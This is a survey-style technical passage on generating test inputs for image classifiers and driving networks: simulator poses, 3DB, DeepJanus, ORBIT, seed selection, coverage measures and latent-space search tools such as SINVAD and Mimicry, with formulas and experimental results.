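Six numbers are few enough that picking poses at random works well. A more directed search tries to raise the score of a chosen wrong class. It needs to know how the score responds to each setting, but ordinary renderers don't provide gradients. The researchers estimated them by changing one setting w at a time by a tiny amount, up and down, and rendering both versions:

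slope ≈ [loss(w + h/2) − loss(w − h/2)] / h

The search moves each setting in the direction that lowers the loss, which is low when the chosen class has a high score. For the typical combination of object and wrong class, the search reached the chosen class in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

The experiments used 30 objects from ImageNet classes that a self-driving car might meet, such as a fire truck and a traffic light. Google's Inception-v3 classifier recognised 83% of typical views of these objects. In random poses, it was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. Starting from a pose that the classifier got right, the smallest forward or backward tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees. These figures are for classifiers of the 2010s, so they are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

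Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a toolkit that varies more of the scene. The user supplies 3D objects and backgrounds and chooses which settings to vary, such as pose, zoom, texture or camera effects. A search policy, which the user can also replace, then picks the combinations to render. In one experiment, the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 generally recognised an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom in front of one sunlit mountain landscape. A tester who varied zoom and background separately would have missed this. In another experiment, the researchers covered objects such as a teapot and a hammer in animal skins. Accuracy fell by 90–95% on images the classifier had previously got right, and its answers usually matched the skin instead of the shape.

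### Systems that are not classifiers

Much simulator-based testing concerns driving systems, which output a steering angle or a braking decision rather than a class, so the generator needs some measure of how badly the drive went. *Testing Vision-based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2018) looks for collisions and near-collisions with pedestrians at high speed. As Zohdinasab and colleagues describe it, the method combines an evolutionary search over the scene's settings with decision trees that group scenarios by those settings. One branch might contain the scenarios with a fast car and a pedestrian who starts close to the road. If many scenarios in a branch end badly, the search concentrates on that branch. This finds dangerous cases efficiently but may leave other regions untested, a problem that DeepHyperion's grid is meant to prevent.

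Riccio and Tonella also used DeepJanus to test a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator. The system's neural network turns camera images into steering angles. DeepJanus described each road by control points along its centre line and moved those points as it did for digits. It replaced the classifier's margin with w/2 − d, where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car 1.5 metres off centre scores 0.5, and a car 2.3 metres off centre has left the lane and scores −0.3.

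American design guidelines set a minimum radius of 47 feet for curves at 15 miles per hour, so a road's validity can be checked without human judges. A network trained on 30 varied roads left the lane on 142 of DeepJanus's roads, but only one of those met the guidelines. A network trained on a single wavy road failed on 229, of which 56 met the guidelines. A count of failures alone would not show that the better-trained network failed almost only on invalid roads.

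### Labels by construction

A simulator can often supply the correct answer along with the image. Alcorn and colleagues' program places a 3D school bus in the scene, so the label is "school bus" in every pose. It needs no photograph of a bus or earlier image that the classifier got right, and a random pose search has no starting image to stay near. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion still start from labelled digits, so the objection that generators stay near their starting images applies to them too. In driving tests, the simulator records the car's position, which shows whether it has left the lane.

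Such a label is certainly true of the scene, but the image may not show enough of the scene to justify it. Some of the random poses put the object more than three times as far from the camera as any typical view, and others hide its usual features. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Their figure of 3.09% covers all poses, including any that a person couldn't recognise. If people fail on some of the same poses, the error rate on valid images must be lower than 97%. Some of the failures are still clearly real, such as an overturned school bus that people can identify at once.

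Changing an object's texture raises a similar question, since a teapot in zebra skin has the shape of one class and the surface of another. 3DB labels the object by its shape. Leclerc and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people usually did the same, which supports counting a classifier's answer of "zebra" as an error.

### Testing without the simulator's labels

Simulators usually provide only the labels their builders needed. PANGU, a simulator widely used by space companies, draws detailed planetary surfaces but doesn't record which pixels show rock and which show sand. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) developed ORBIT, a method for testing networks when the simulator doesn't provide the labels. They tested it on a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel rather than one class to the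 whole image. The network marks terrain in pictures of Mars and was developed in a project with the European Space Agency.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels the network marked correctly by that number plus the pixels the network wrongly included and those it missed. It then averages the results over the classes. If the network finds 60 of 80 rock pixels and marks 20 others as rock by mistake, the score for rock is 60 / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.6.

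ORBIT searches over the position and orientation of a simulated rover. The simulator draws what the rover would see, a GAN makes the picture look more like a real photograph, and the network marks the terrain. NSGA-II, the algorithm that DeepJanus uses, looks for images that differ from those already found and that the network probably gets wrong. Without correct answers, it has to estimate the second property. Attaoui and Pastore compared four ways of doing so:

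- **Flipping.** Mirror the image and run the network again. The mirrored result should match the first one, so a low mIoU between the two signals an error.
- **Noise.** Add random noise to the image and compare the two results in the same way.
- **Surprise.** Measure how far the network's neuron outputs are from those for the nearest training image.
- **Dropout.** Run the network five times with different neurons switched off and measure how much the results vary.

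For the flipping and noise measures, the researchers first trained the network for 20 more rounds, with half the images mirrored or made noisy to match the measure. Otherwise, the network might have failed on such images only because it had not been trained on them.

Their simulator can produce terrain labels, but they kept these out of the four estimates and used them to score the generated images afterwards. They also compared ORBIT with random rover positions and with DESIGNATE, their earlier method, whose search uses the true labels. Each method ran ten times, and the table gives the medians. A lower score on the generated images means the search found worse failures, and a greater distance means the images were more varied.

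| What guided the search | mIoU on generated images | Distance to nearest other image | mIoU on real test images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 12.94 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 13.01 | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 13.37 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 12.87 | 0.49 |
| True labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 12.77 | 0.53 |
| Nothing (random) | 0.64 | 5.88 | 0.49 |

Flipping found slightly worse failures than using the true labels did. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that flipping beats dropout because when two results conflict, at least one must be wrong, while an uncertain network may still be right. But like differential testing, flipping misses any mistake that appears in both results.

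The benefit for retraining was modest. The original network scored 0.44 on real test images, and further training on real images alone raised this to 0.47. Adding the images from the flipping search raised it to 0.50, only 0.01 more than adding random ones. The difference was larger on the hardest images. The score that 95% of the test images exceeded was 0.20 after retraining with the flipping images and 0.11 with the random ones. It was 0.17 without any generated images, so the random ones seem to have lowered scores on the hardest images.

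In these experiments, the GAN used the true terrain map to paint each image so that every method got the same kind of images. A final experiment replaced that GAN with CycleGAN, which converts the simulator's picture directly and needs no labels. Retraining worked about as well, with a median of 0.51 for flipping. An engineer whose simulator had no labels would have to mark the terrain by hand before retraining, but each flipping run produced only about 74 images.

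### The gap between rendered and real images

A classifier may fail on a rendered image because the scene is unusual or because the rendering looks artificial. Testing it on ordinary rendered scenes first is one way to tell these causes apart. Alcorn and colleagues did this with 36 typical views of each object, and the classifier was 83% accurate on them, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs. They also matched 116 renders to real photographs of objects in the same pose and judged that most of the renders could pass for photographs when seen alone. They then found real photographs of objects in odd poses that the classifier got wrong, and reproduced those poses with their 3D objects.

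An average can hide large gaps for particular objects. Leclerc and colleagues rendered their objects in easy poses on a white background and compared ResNet-18's accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Accuracy was 100% on the renders and 66% on the photographs for the baseball, 17.5% and 84% for the bowl, and 13.4% and 42% for the mug. The photographs show many different bowls and the renders only one, so part of the difference may come from the choice of bowl. Still, a tester would learn little from seeing the model misclassify the bowl in a strange pose, because it usually misclassified the bowl in easy poses too. The most direct check available is to test physical objects, and Leclerc and colleagues report that weaknesses they found in simulation also appeared there.

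Using a GAN to narrow the gap can make the label wrong. If the simulated scene contains a small, distant rock and the GAN leaves it out, a network that correctly marks only sand will be scored as wrong against the simulator's label. Attaoui and Pastore could not rule this out for CycleGAN, so they didn't use the simulator's labels to score its images. They compared the two GANs by other measures and found, for example, that both led the search to mostly the same kinds of terrain.

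### Someone has to build the description first

All these methods depend on a good description of the domain, and a description that suits one dataset may fail on a similar one. In their later comparison of generators, Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus's curves to represent the house numbers in SVHN. The curves kept the digits' outlines but lost the colours and backgrounds, producing black-and-white drawings. Two automatic checks that compare an image with the training data accepted at most 1% of these drawings, and people saw the original digit in only 9% of those they considered valid. Riccio and Tonella found no effective description for ImageNet photographs and left DeepJanus out of that part of the comparison.

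Renderers can depict some ImageNet objects, but adding each object takes work. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D objects and kept the 30 that looked best, each from a different class. Leclerc and colleagues collected objects for 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many of the other classes, such as pizza, vary in ways that a single 3D object can't represent. Attaoui and Pastore also point out that start-ups building navigation software for spacecraft may not be able to afford to extend a simulator.

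Having only one object per class also limits how well a developer can repair a classifier. Alcorn and colleagues retrained an older classifier, AlexNet, on random poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on new poses of those objects, but was still 89.2% on different objects from the same classes.

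## Do known-label starting images leave most of the input space untested?

Generators that change pixels make small changes to existing images. Riccio and Tonella argue that these tools may therefore never leave the regions they can reach from their labelled seeds, "leaving many other valid input regions untested". Maryam and colleagues extend this objection to generators that edit vector drawings or simulator settings. They write that all of these tools can only modify images with known labels, which leaves "significant portions of the input space untested". Neither paper measures the untested part. Their experiments count failures and check whether the images are valid and keep their labels.

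Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every test lies within some permitted distance of a seed.
2. Some valid images lie outside all of these neighbourhoods.
3. Therefore the generator never tests those images.

The reasoning is sound, and it's easy to find valid images outside the neighbourhoods, such as a 9 on a grey background. But the conclusion is weak, because no method produces a test set that contains every valid image. The objection matters only if the untested part is large or contains errors that tests near the seeds wouldn't reveal.

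### How much is "most"?

One way to measure the untested part is by volume. Put each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every possible image is then a point in a 784-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. If a generator may change each pixel by at most 0.1, the pixel can end up anywhere in a range at most 0.2 wide, so the neighbourhood of one seed fills at most

0.2^784 ≈ 10^−548

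of the cube. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Even if none of their neighbourhoods overlapped, together they would fill at most

60,000 × 10^−548 ≈ 10^−543.

This is weak support for the objection, because nearly all of the cube is noise that nobody wants to test. Even if each pixel could change by up to 0.4, which is enough for people to turn most digits into others by hand, a neighbourhood would fill only 0.8^784 of the cube, or about 10^−76.

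Generators that need no seeds do no better when coverage is measured by volume. A VAE that builds digit images from ten numbers can only produce images on a surface with at most ten dimensions. That surface has no volume in the 784-dimensional input space, just as an infinitely thin sheet of paper takes up no room in a box.

A useful measure has to exclude noise. It could count every valid image equally or weight each one by how often the classifier will receive it in use, and the two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose 98% of the images a digit classifier receives show white digits on black and 2% show white digits on grey, and the seeds' neighbourhoods contain every digit on black but none on grey. Weighted by use, the generator leaves 2% untested. But if each digit could appear on any of 100 shades of grey, and every distinct image counted equally, it would leave 99% untested.

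Neither figure measures how many errors the tester would miss. Testing a 9 on black is enough if the classifier gives the same label to a 9 on dark grey, but if grey backgrounds cause errors, the 2% could contain most of its failures.

### A starting image and a known label are separate requirements

A test generator may need an image to start from, and it may separately need to know the correct class beforehand. Some tools need only one of these, and others need neither. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool of the second kind, CIT4DNN. It picks latent vectors spread systematically over a VAE's latent space, turns them into images and reports a failure when two networks disagree.

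| | Needs the correct class beforehand | Doesn't need the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a starting image** | DeepHunter alters images that the classifier gets right | DeepXplore alters images on which several networks agree |
| **Needs no starting image** | Random poses of a 3D object, whose class the tester knows | CIT4DNN decodes new latent vectors and compares two networks |

The starting image ties a generator to one part of the input space. The known label restricts it less directly, because the changes must stay small enough for the label to remain correct. DeepXplore avoids this limit by comparing the outputs of several networks, and it can start from unlabelled photographs, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

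Maryam and colleagues tested GAN and diffusion generators that need a chosen class but no image, and a VAE generator that needs a labelled test image, as DeepHunter does.

### Which generators stay near their seeds?

DeepHunter and DLFuzz limit how far repeated changes can move an image from its seed, so the claim that every test lies close to a seed fits them best. It fits DeepXplore less well, because DeepXplore's lighting changes can be large.

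DeepHyperion is designed to move away from its seeds, since it repeatedly alters its own digits to fill new cells of its grid. It still can't draw a 9 on grey because it represents every digit as white strokes on black. Replacing the seeds, or even generating the strokes from scratch, would not fix this, but adding a background colour to the representation might.

Simulator-based tools may have no starting image. Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, describe two that start from lists of simulator settings. FITEST, which tests self-driving systems, seeks a varied initial set of random settings by maximising the distances between them. SEDE also measures the distance from each list of settings to its nearest neighbour and favours the more isolated ones. Both can start in parts of the simulator's range for which nobody has a photograph. The broad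 version of the objection is therefore wrong about some simulator-based tools, though they can only test images the simulator can produce.

### Does it matter which seeds a tester picks?

The choice of seed images would matter little if pixel-changing tools could produce images very different from their seeds. Zhi and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. Testers usually pick seeds at random from a dataset, and sometimes pick only a few. The original experiments with DeepTest, another tool that transforms existing images, used 100 seeds.

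The researchers compared random seeds with seeds selected in several other ways. They used MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), with two networks for each dataset. They tried seven testing setups, including DeepHunter, DLFuzz and random mutation, and made more than 14,000 runs. Every tool ran for 5,000 iterations except DLFuzz, which has no iteration setting.

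One method selected images for high neuron coverage by repeatedly picking the image that reached the most neuron states that earlier picks had not reached. Another used the classifier's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest scores. A small gap suggests that the image lies near the decision boundary.

The table shows DeepHunter's results on one MNIST network, with 200 seeds per run. It uses the finer kind of coverage, which counts the sections of each neuron's output range that the tests reach.

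| How they chose the 200 seeds | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.3% | 1,136 |
| For high coverage | 80.1% | 1,767 |
| Lowest confidence | 61.8% | 6,883 |
| Highest confidence | 62.3% | 632 |
| Largest pixel distances between seeds | 71.1% | 2,020 |
| Some for coverage, the rest for low confidence and steep gradients | 76.2% | 3,748 |

The seeds chosen for coverage gave DeepHunter higher coverage than random seeds throughout the 5,000 iterations. This supports the narrow version of the objection, because DeepHunter didn't move far enough to make up for worse seeds. But it also shows that a tester can keep using seeds and reduce the problem by choosing them better. The same method raised DeepHunter's coverage from 57.2% to 71.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 72.3% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

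The low-confidence seeds led to six times as many failures as random ones but reached fewer neuron states. A tester who judged seeds only by failure count would choose them and explore a narrower range of the network's behaviour. When plain neuron coverage guided DeepHunter instead, low-confidence seeds again led to more failures, with 8,455 against 2,424 for random seeds and 2,256 for high-confidence ones. No way of choosing seeds was reliably best for improving a network through retraining.

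However, neuron coverage is a poor measure of the share of valid images tested. On SVHN, even the best seeds reached only 1.01% of the sections of the neurons' ranges, compared with 0.85% for random seeds. A few unusual training images had widened these ranges so much that most other images fell into the same sections. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three networks, at a threshold of 0.75. A tester can't determine from these figures whether any legible digit would activate the remaining neurons.

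### The images that testers throw away

Many generators narrow the choice of seeds further by keeping only those that the classifier classifies correctly, since a generator can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the answer is already wrong. Maryam and colleagues' program, for example, stops when the seed is misclassified.

Each generative model produced 100 seeds for each task. For MNIST, between 87 and 99 of each model's seeds were usable. For CIFAR-10, 87 of the diffusion model's seeds were usable, but only 69 of the GAN's and 39 of the VAE's. For ImageNet's teddy bear class, the VAE produced 14 usable seeds. Many of its rejected images were probably poor pictures, because VAEs are bad at generating complex photographs. Others may have been recognisable bears that the classifier got wrong.

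A rule that discards test-set photographs the classifier misreads keeps the tester from exploring around them, though the ordinary accuracy test has already counted those errors. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since images on which the classifier was unsure led to far more failures than images on which it was confident. If errors cluster around difficult images, the rule steers the search away from some of the places where errors are most common. It also affects generators that don't use starting images, as the rejected GAN and diffusion seeds show.

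### Measuring coverage by kinds of image

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, propose a measure that comes closer to what the objection needs. Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) asks how many combinations of image features a test set contains, and it never looks inside the classifier. The calculation has five steps:

1. Filter out images that look unlike the training data.
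2. Use a VAE, trained on the same data as the classifier, to turn each remaining image into a latent vector.
3. Ignore any position in the vector that hardly varies from one image to another.
4. Divide the range of each remaining position into intervals that are equally probable.
5. Count the combinations of intervals in the test set and divide by the number of possible combinations, leaving out very improbable ones.

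In a small example, Dola and colleagues start with four pictures of simple shapes. The filter rejects one that is completely black. The VAE encodes each of the other three as five useful numbers, and each number's range has four intervals, for 20 in all. The three pictures cover 11 of these intervals, or 55%. The researchers then choose two latent vectors that cover the remaining nine intervals and decode them into new pictures, which brings coverage to 100%.

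Counting single intervals is a weak test, because a set could contain thick digits and slanted digits but no thick, slanted ones. The main experiments therefore count combinations of three. With k useful numbers and p intervals for each, the number of three-way combinations is

C(k, 3) · p³

where C(k, 3) is the number of ways to choose three of the k numbers. The best MNIST model had nine useful numbers, each with 20 intervals, which gives 84 × 8,000 = 672,000 combinations before the improbable ones are left out. One image contains 84 of them, so covering them all would take at least 8,000 images. Testing every combination of all nine numbers would take 20^9 images, or about 512 billion.

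Latent-space coverage is a better measure than volume of how much known-label starting images leave untested. Faint noise on an image of a 9 should barely change its latent vector, so a thousand noisy copies of one seed would add little coverage.

An experiment tested whether IDC responds to variety, using 737,280 artificial pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart in different sizes, rotations and positions. A set containing two of the six size ranges had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding 12,278 pictures with a third size range raised this to 70.93%, while instead adding 221,212 pictures without new sizes raised it only to 63.16%. In 585 of 750 such comparisons, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more. Rotation was an exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

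The evidence linking IDC to errors is weaker than it looks. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one. Adding images can't reduce either coverage or the number of errors, so the two had to rise together. Comparing sets of the same size would be more informative.

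IDC also can't give a single figure for how much of the input space is untested, because its coverage depends on the settings. The researchers chose 20 intervals so that none of the standard test sets would exceed 80% coverage, leaving room to measure improvements. Wider intervals would have given higher coverage for the same images, so the missing 20% isn't a finding about the datasets.

The filter also limits what IDC can measure. *TEASMA* (2023), a paper on judging whether a test set is adequate, points out that IDC covers only images that follow the training distribution. If the filter rejects a 9 on grey, IDC counts it as neither tested nor untested. IDC can show whether a generator has missed unusual combinations of slant and thickness, but not whether it has missed legible digits unlike any in MNIST, which are an important part of critics' concern.

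Dola and colleagues generated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with DeepTest and DeepXplore, and three filters each rejected between 155 and 372 of them. So starting from dataset images didn't keep all the tests inside the training distribution, though some of the rejected images may have been invalid.

### Have researchers compared generators with and without seeds?

No study appears to have compared the coverage of the two kinds of generator given equal time and hardware, using a measure that neither was designed to maximise. Dola and colleagues' experiments with CIT4DNN come closest.

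In one experiment, CIT4DNN and DeepHyperion-CS, a newer version of DeepHyperion, each had up to an hour to generate MNIST digits. They were compared by how many cells their digits filled in grids that each paired two features from slant, stroke thickness and gaps. Although DeepHyperion-CS is designed to fill such grids, CIT4DNN filled more cells in every grid when it generated both ordinary and rare digits, and it finished in under two minutes. The checks of image quality covered only ordinary digits, so some of the extra cells may contain rare digits that people can't read.

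Another experiment compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, which starts from encoded images and searches a VAE's latent space. For ordinary images, CIT4DNN reached about five times as many three-way combinations in minutes as SINVAD did in five hours. But CIT4DNN is designed to reach 100% on this measure, while SINVAD searches for failures, and the two ran on different machines. On MNIST, SINVAD found 842 failures, compared with 671 in CIT4DNN's first run. A larger CIT4DNN run found 1,339 in 50 seconds.

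Random sampling uses no seeds and has no coverage goal. It covered every three-way combination of ordinary MNIST digits in 137 seconds with about 100,000 latent vectors, while CIT4DNN needed about 14,600 vectors and 15 seconds. For rare digits, however, random sampling reached only 88% coverage after an hour and 1.5 billion draws, because almost all of the draws landed outside the rare region. A generator that doesn't use seeds may therefore still miss unusual images.

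These rare regions may be worth testing. The two MNIST networks disagreed on 5% of CIT4DNN's ordinary digits and on 20% of its rarest ones. Critics of labelled seeds would expect this, although a disagreement about an illegible digit isn't a real failure. The pattern didn't hold for simulated driving images, where two steering networks disagreed about equally often in ordinary and rare cases.

A fair test would compare generators with and without seed images on the same classifier, using the same computer and the same amount of time. People would judge the images before anyone measured coverage, because otherwise a generator could score well by filling the input space with images that nobody can recognise.

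### Why testers still use labelled seeds

A labelled seed image already comes with the expected answer, which usually stays correct when the changes to the image are small and suit the dataset. CIT4DNN also avoids labelling, but it needs a second network and, like other methods that compare networks, misses mistakes that both networks make.

Failures near a seed are also easier to diagnose, because the tester can compare the misclassified image with a similar one that the classifier gets right. If the classifier labels a 9 as a 4 after the loop opens slightly, the opening is the likely cause. A 9 generated without a seed doesn't come with a similar, correctly classified image. It may be slanted, thin and badly closed all at once, and the tester must run more tests to find out which of these caused the error.

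Testers can also add seeds from outside the dataset. Someone worried about grey backgrounds could photograph 50 handwritten digits on grey paper and label them in a few minutes. DeepHunter could then start from the photos the classifier got right. If the classifier got them all wrong, the tester would have found the problem without generating any images.

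## How do generators search a learned space of images?

A test generator can also use a generative model to make images, and vary them by changing the latent vector, the list of numbers the model turns into an image. Changing a few of these numbers might slant a 9 and narrow its loop at the same time, and the result usually still looks like a digit. The model has learned from examples what the images look like, so testers don't have to describe digits as curves or build 3D objects first.

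### A genetic search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues wrote one search program and combined it with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion, so that they could compare the three under the same conditions. The program needs a seed vector and the class that its image should show. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly breeds new ones from the best:

1. Turn the seed vector into an image and classify it. If the classifier doesn't return the expected class, give up on this seed.
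2. Make 25 altered copies of the vector by adding random noise.
3. Turn all 25 vectors into images and score each one using the classifier's output.
4. If the classifier gets the image with the lowest score wrong, save that image and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the 10 vectors with the lowest scores and discard the rest.
6. Breed 15 new vectors from those 10 and return to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

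The score, or fitness, is the softmax score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class:

fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), over all classes i other than the expected one

If a classifier scores an altered 9 at 0.70 for "9" and 0.20 for "4", the image's fitness is the margin between the two scores, 0.50. If a later version gets 0.41 for "9" and 0.46 for "4", its fitness is −0.05. A negative fitness means a misclassification, so the search stops. DeepJanus uses the same margin.

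Adding noise to a vector is called mutation and follows the formula

z′ = z + ε · δ

Here z is the old vector, δ is the step size, and ε contains one random number for each entry of z, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Breeding combines mutation with two other operations, crossover and clamping. Crossover cuts two parent vectors at the same random position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Clamping comes last and moves any number outside the range observed during the generative model's training to the nearest end of that range. For example, if the parents are (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 1.0) and (0.4, −0.9, 0.1, 1.2) and the cut falls in the middle, crossover gives (0.2, −1.1, 0.1, 1.2). With δ = 0.1 and ε = (0.5, −2, 1, 0.3), mutation turns this into (0.25, −1.3, 0.2, 1.23). If the training values ran from −1.25 to 1.25, clamping then changes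 −1.3 to −1.25. Maryam and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the images needed clamping to stay valid.

The step size starts at either a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the range of the model's latent values, so a range from −4 to 4 gives a starting step of 0.008 or 0.0008. The program doubles the step after a round that doesn't improve the best score and resets it after a round that does. Ten rounds in a row without improvement would make the step 1,024 times as large.

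On MNIST, the size of the starting step greatly affected how often the search succeeded. With the smaller step, the search changed the classifier's answer for 4 of 99 VAE seeds, 8 of 99 GAN seeds and 44 of 87 diffusion seeds. With the larger step, it did so for all the VAE and diffusion seeds and 96 of the 99 GAN seeds. These counts include images that people couldn't read or would put in another class.

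Stable Diffusion needed the fewest rounds on MNIST, an average of 27 with the larger step, compared with 63 for the VAE. But at 25 images per round and the times per image that Maryam and colleagues measured, Stable Diffusion would spend almost 11 minutes generating images for each failure, while the VAE would spend less than half a second.

For ImageNet's teddy bears, the VAE needed only 1.4 rounds on average. Maryam and colleagues credit its smooth latent space, in which changing the vector tends to directly affect the image. Another possible reason is that the VAE's teddy bear images were poor, so the classifier may have barely recognised them to begin with.

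### A latent space isn't always smaller

Maryam and colleagues say that searching a latent space is more efficient than searching pixels, partly because latent spaces have fewer dimensions. The latent spaces of their VAEs and GANs do have fewer, between 100 and 1,024. But Stable Diffusion's has 16,384, which is more than the number of pixel values in an image from any of their datasets except ImageNet.

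Stable Diffusion still needed fewer rounds than the other two models on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so having few dimensions can't be the only advantage of latent search. A more general advantage is that nearby latent vectors tend to give plausible images, whereas random pixel changes mostly give noise.

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) compared two searches for an image with a chosen level of surprise, a measure of how far the classifier's neuron outputs are from those for its training images. Both searches began at random and kept any change that brought the image closer to that level. The search over pixels produced something like television static, while the search over a VAE's latent vectors produced a shape that looked like a digit, although the two images scored equally well. Kang and colleagues judged the images' appearance by eye from examples.

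### SINVAD and the nearest different answer

SINVAD, the tool that Kang and colleagues built, encodes a test image with a VAE and runs a genetic search around the resulting vector. It looks for the closest image that changes the classifier's answer. Let x₀ be the original image, x a new one and E(x) the vector that the encoder gives for x. The fitness is

f(x) = ∞ if the classifier gives x and x₀ the same class, and |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise

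Lower scores are better, so the search first has to find any image that the classifier labels differently from the seed, and then moves back towards the seed. Every candidate has an infinite score until the search finds such an image. Maryam and colleagues' fitness function gives more guidance at that stage, but it doesn't reward staying close to the seed.

SINVAD's images end up near the decision boundary. Kang and colleagues checked this by switching off random neurons in the classifier and measuring how much its predictions varied. On MNIST, the predictions varied about five times as much for SINVAD's images as for ordinary test images. Such images can be ambiguous to people too. One published example could be either a 4 or a 9, so a classifier that changes its answer on it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

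Kang and colleagues also used the search to find pairs of classes that a classifier is likely to confuse. They tried to turn images of one class into images that the classifier would put in another chosen class, and recorded how often the search succeeded. Then they deliberately mixed up some of the 0 and 1 labels in the training data. As they mixed up more labels, the success rate for that pair rose steadily, while the error rate on the ordinary test set rose noticeably only after they had mixed up many. A tester could therefore learn from the search's success rate even without treating each image as a failure.

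### Changing a GAN's layers, or covering combinations

A change to a latent vector passes through the whole generative model and can alter many aspects of the image at once. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a GAN, which builds an image through a series of layers, and alters the numbers that the first layers pass on. According to *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025), these numbers represent high-level features, and altering them can change an object's shape, location, texture or colour. Dunn and colleagues specified the class for the GAN to generate, so they didn't need a labelled photograph. Maryam and colleagues took the idea of clamping from Dunn and colleagues.

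CIT4DNN, the tool by Dola and colleagues that compares two networks, doesn't search for errors. It chooses latent vectors that cover the combinations of intervals that Input Distribution Coverage counts. A small example shows why this takes fewer images than trying everything. Suppose there are three latent numbers and each can be low or high, which gives eight possible vectors. Four of them are enough to include every combination of any two numbers:

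- low, low, low
- low, high, high
- high, low, high
- high, high, low

For each of the three pairs of numbers, the list contains low–low, low–high, high–low and high–high. The saving grows quickly with more numbers and more intervals. But CIT4DNN doesn't use the classifier's scores, so it can't concentrate on places where the classifier is close to an error.

### Mixing two images

Mimicry, Weißl and colleagues' tool, moves an image towards a specific rival class. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts its random vector into a series of style vectors, one for each layer of the network that generates the image. In the StyleGAN2 version, the first three layers tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest mostly control colour.

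To test a classifier on the digit 5, Mimicry works as follows:

1. Generate a random 5. If the classifier doesn't answer 5, draw another.
2. Find the classifier's second most likely class, say 6, and generate a 6.
3. Mix the two sets of style vectors, layer by layer.
4. Search for the mixture that makes the classifier most undecided between the two classes.

The mixing formula for each layer is

w′ = κ · w₀ + (1 − κ) · w₁

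where w₀ is the style vector of the 5, w₁ is that of the 6, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each layer has its own weight, so the result could have almost the shape of the 5 and the stroke texture of the 6. The search changes only these weights.

Mimicry measures the classifier's indecision by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by their sum, and lower values are better. Scores of 0.70 and 0.20 give 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56, while scores of 0.46 and 0.41 give 0.05 / 0.87, or 0.06. Dividing by the sum matters when other classes also have high scores. Scores of 0.25 and 0.20 have the same gap of 0.05 but give 0.11, because their sum is smaller. A second goal rewards weights that differ from those already tried.

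Mimicry searches for the boundary, so its final image may lie on either side and needn't be misclassified. Weißl and colleagues compared it with SINVAD and DeepJanus, allowing each tool up to 15,000 classifications per image. They measured how often the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two answers, a sign that the image had missed the intended boundary. For Mimicry this happened at most 1% of the time on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 7% of the time on ImageNet. SINVAD's rate rose from 1% on MNIST to 59% on ImageNet, where it mostly blurred the photographs.

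Mimicry's control came at a price in speed. For 15,000 classifications on MNIST, it took 79 seconds and SINVAD took 3.

### Staying close to the average image

StyleGAN also has a setting called truncation, which moves a style vector towards the average style vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

The vector is unchanged at ψ = 1 and keeps 60% of its distance from the average at ψ = 0.6. The resulting images look more typical and usually more realistic, but vary less.

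Merabishvili and colleagues tested how truncation affects Mimicry's style mixing. For each setting, they collected 25 generated images that had changed the classifier's answer and asked two assessors whether each was a valid example of its class. On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 13 without truncation and 17 at ψ = 0.6. With so few images and assessors, the exact best value of ψ is uncertain.

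This gain came with less variety. The average visual difference between accepted MNIST digits was about a fifth smaller at ψ = 0.6 than without truncation. Truncation can therefore give testers more readable images but fewer unusual ones, which is a drawback if they are using a generator to find unusual images.

### Changing one visual feature at a time

Mixing whole layers can still change several features at once, so a tester may not know which one caused an error. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) addressed this in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* with a tool called Detect, which changes single channels, the individual numbers within StyleGAN's layers. Their face generator has 9,088 channels, many of which control something a person can name, such as eyebrows or glasses frames.

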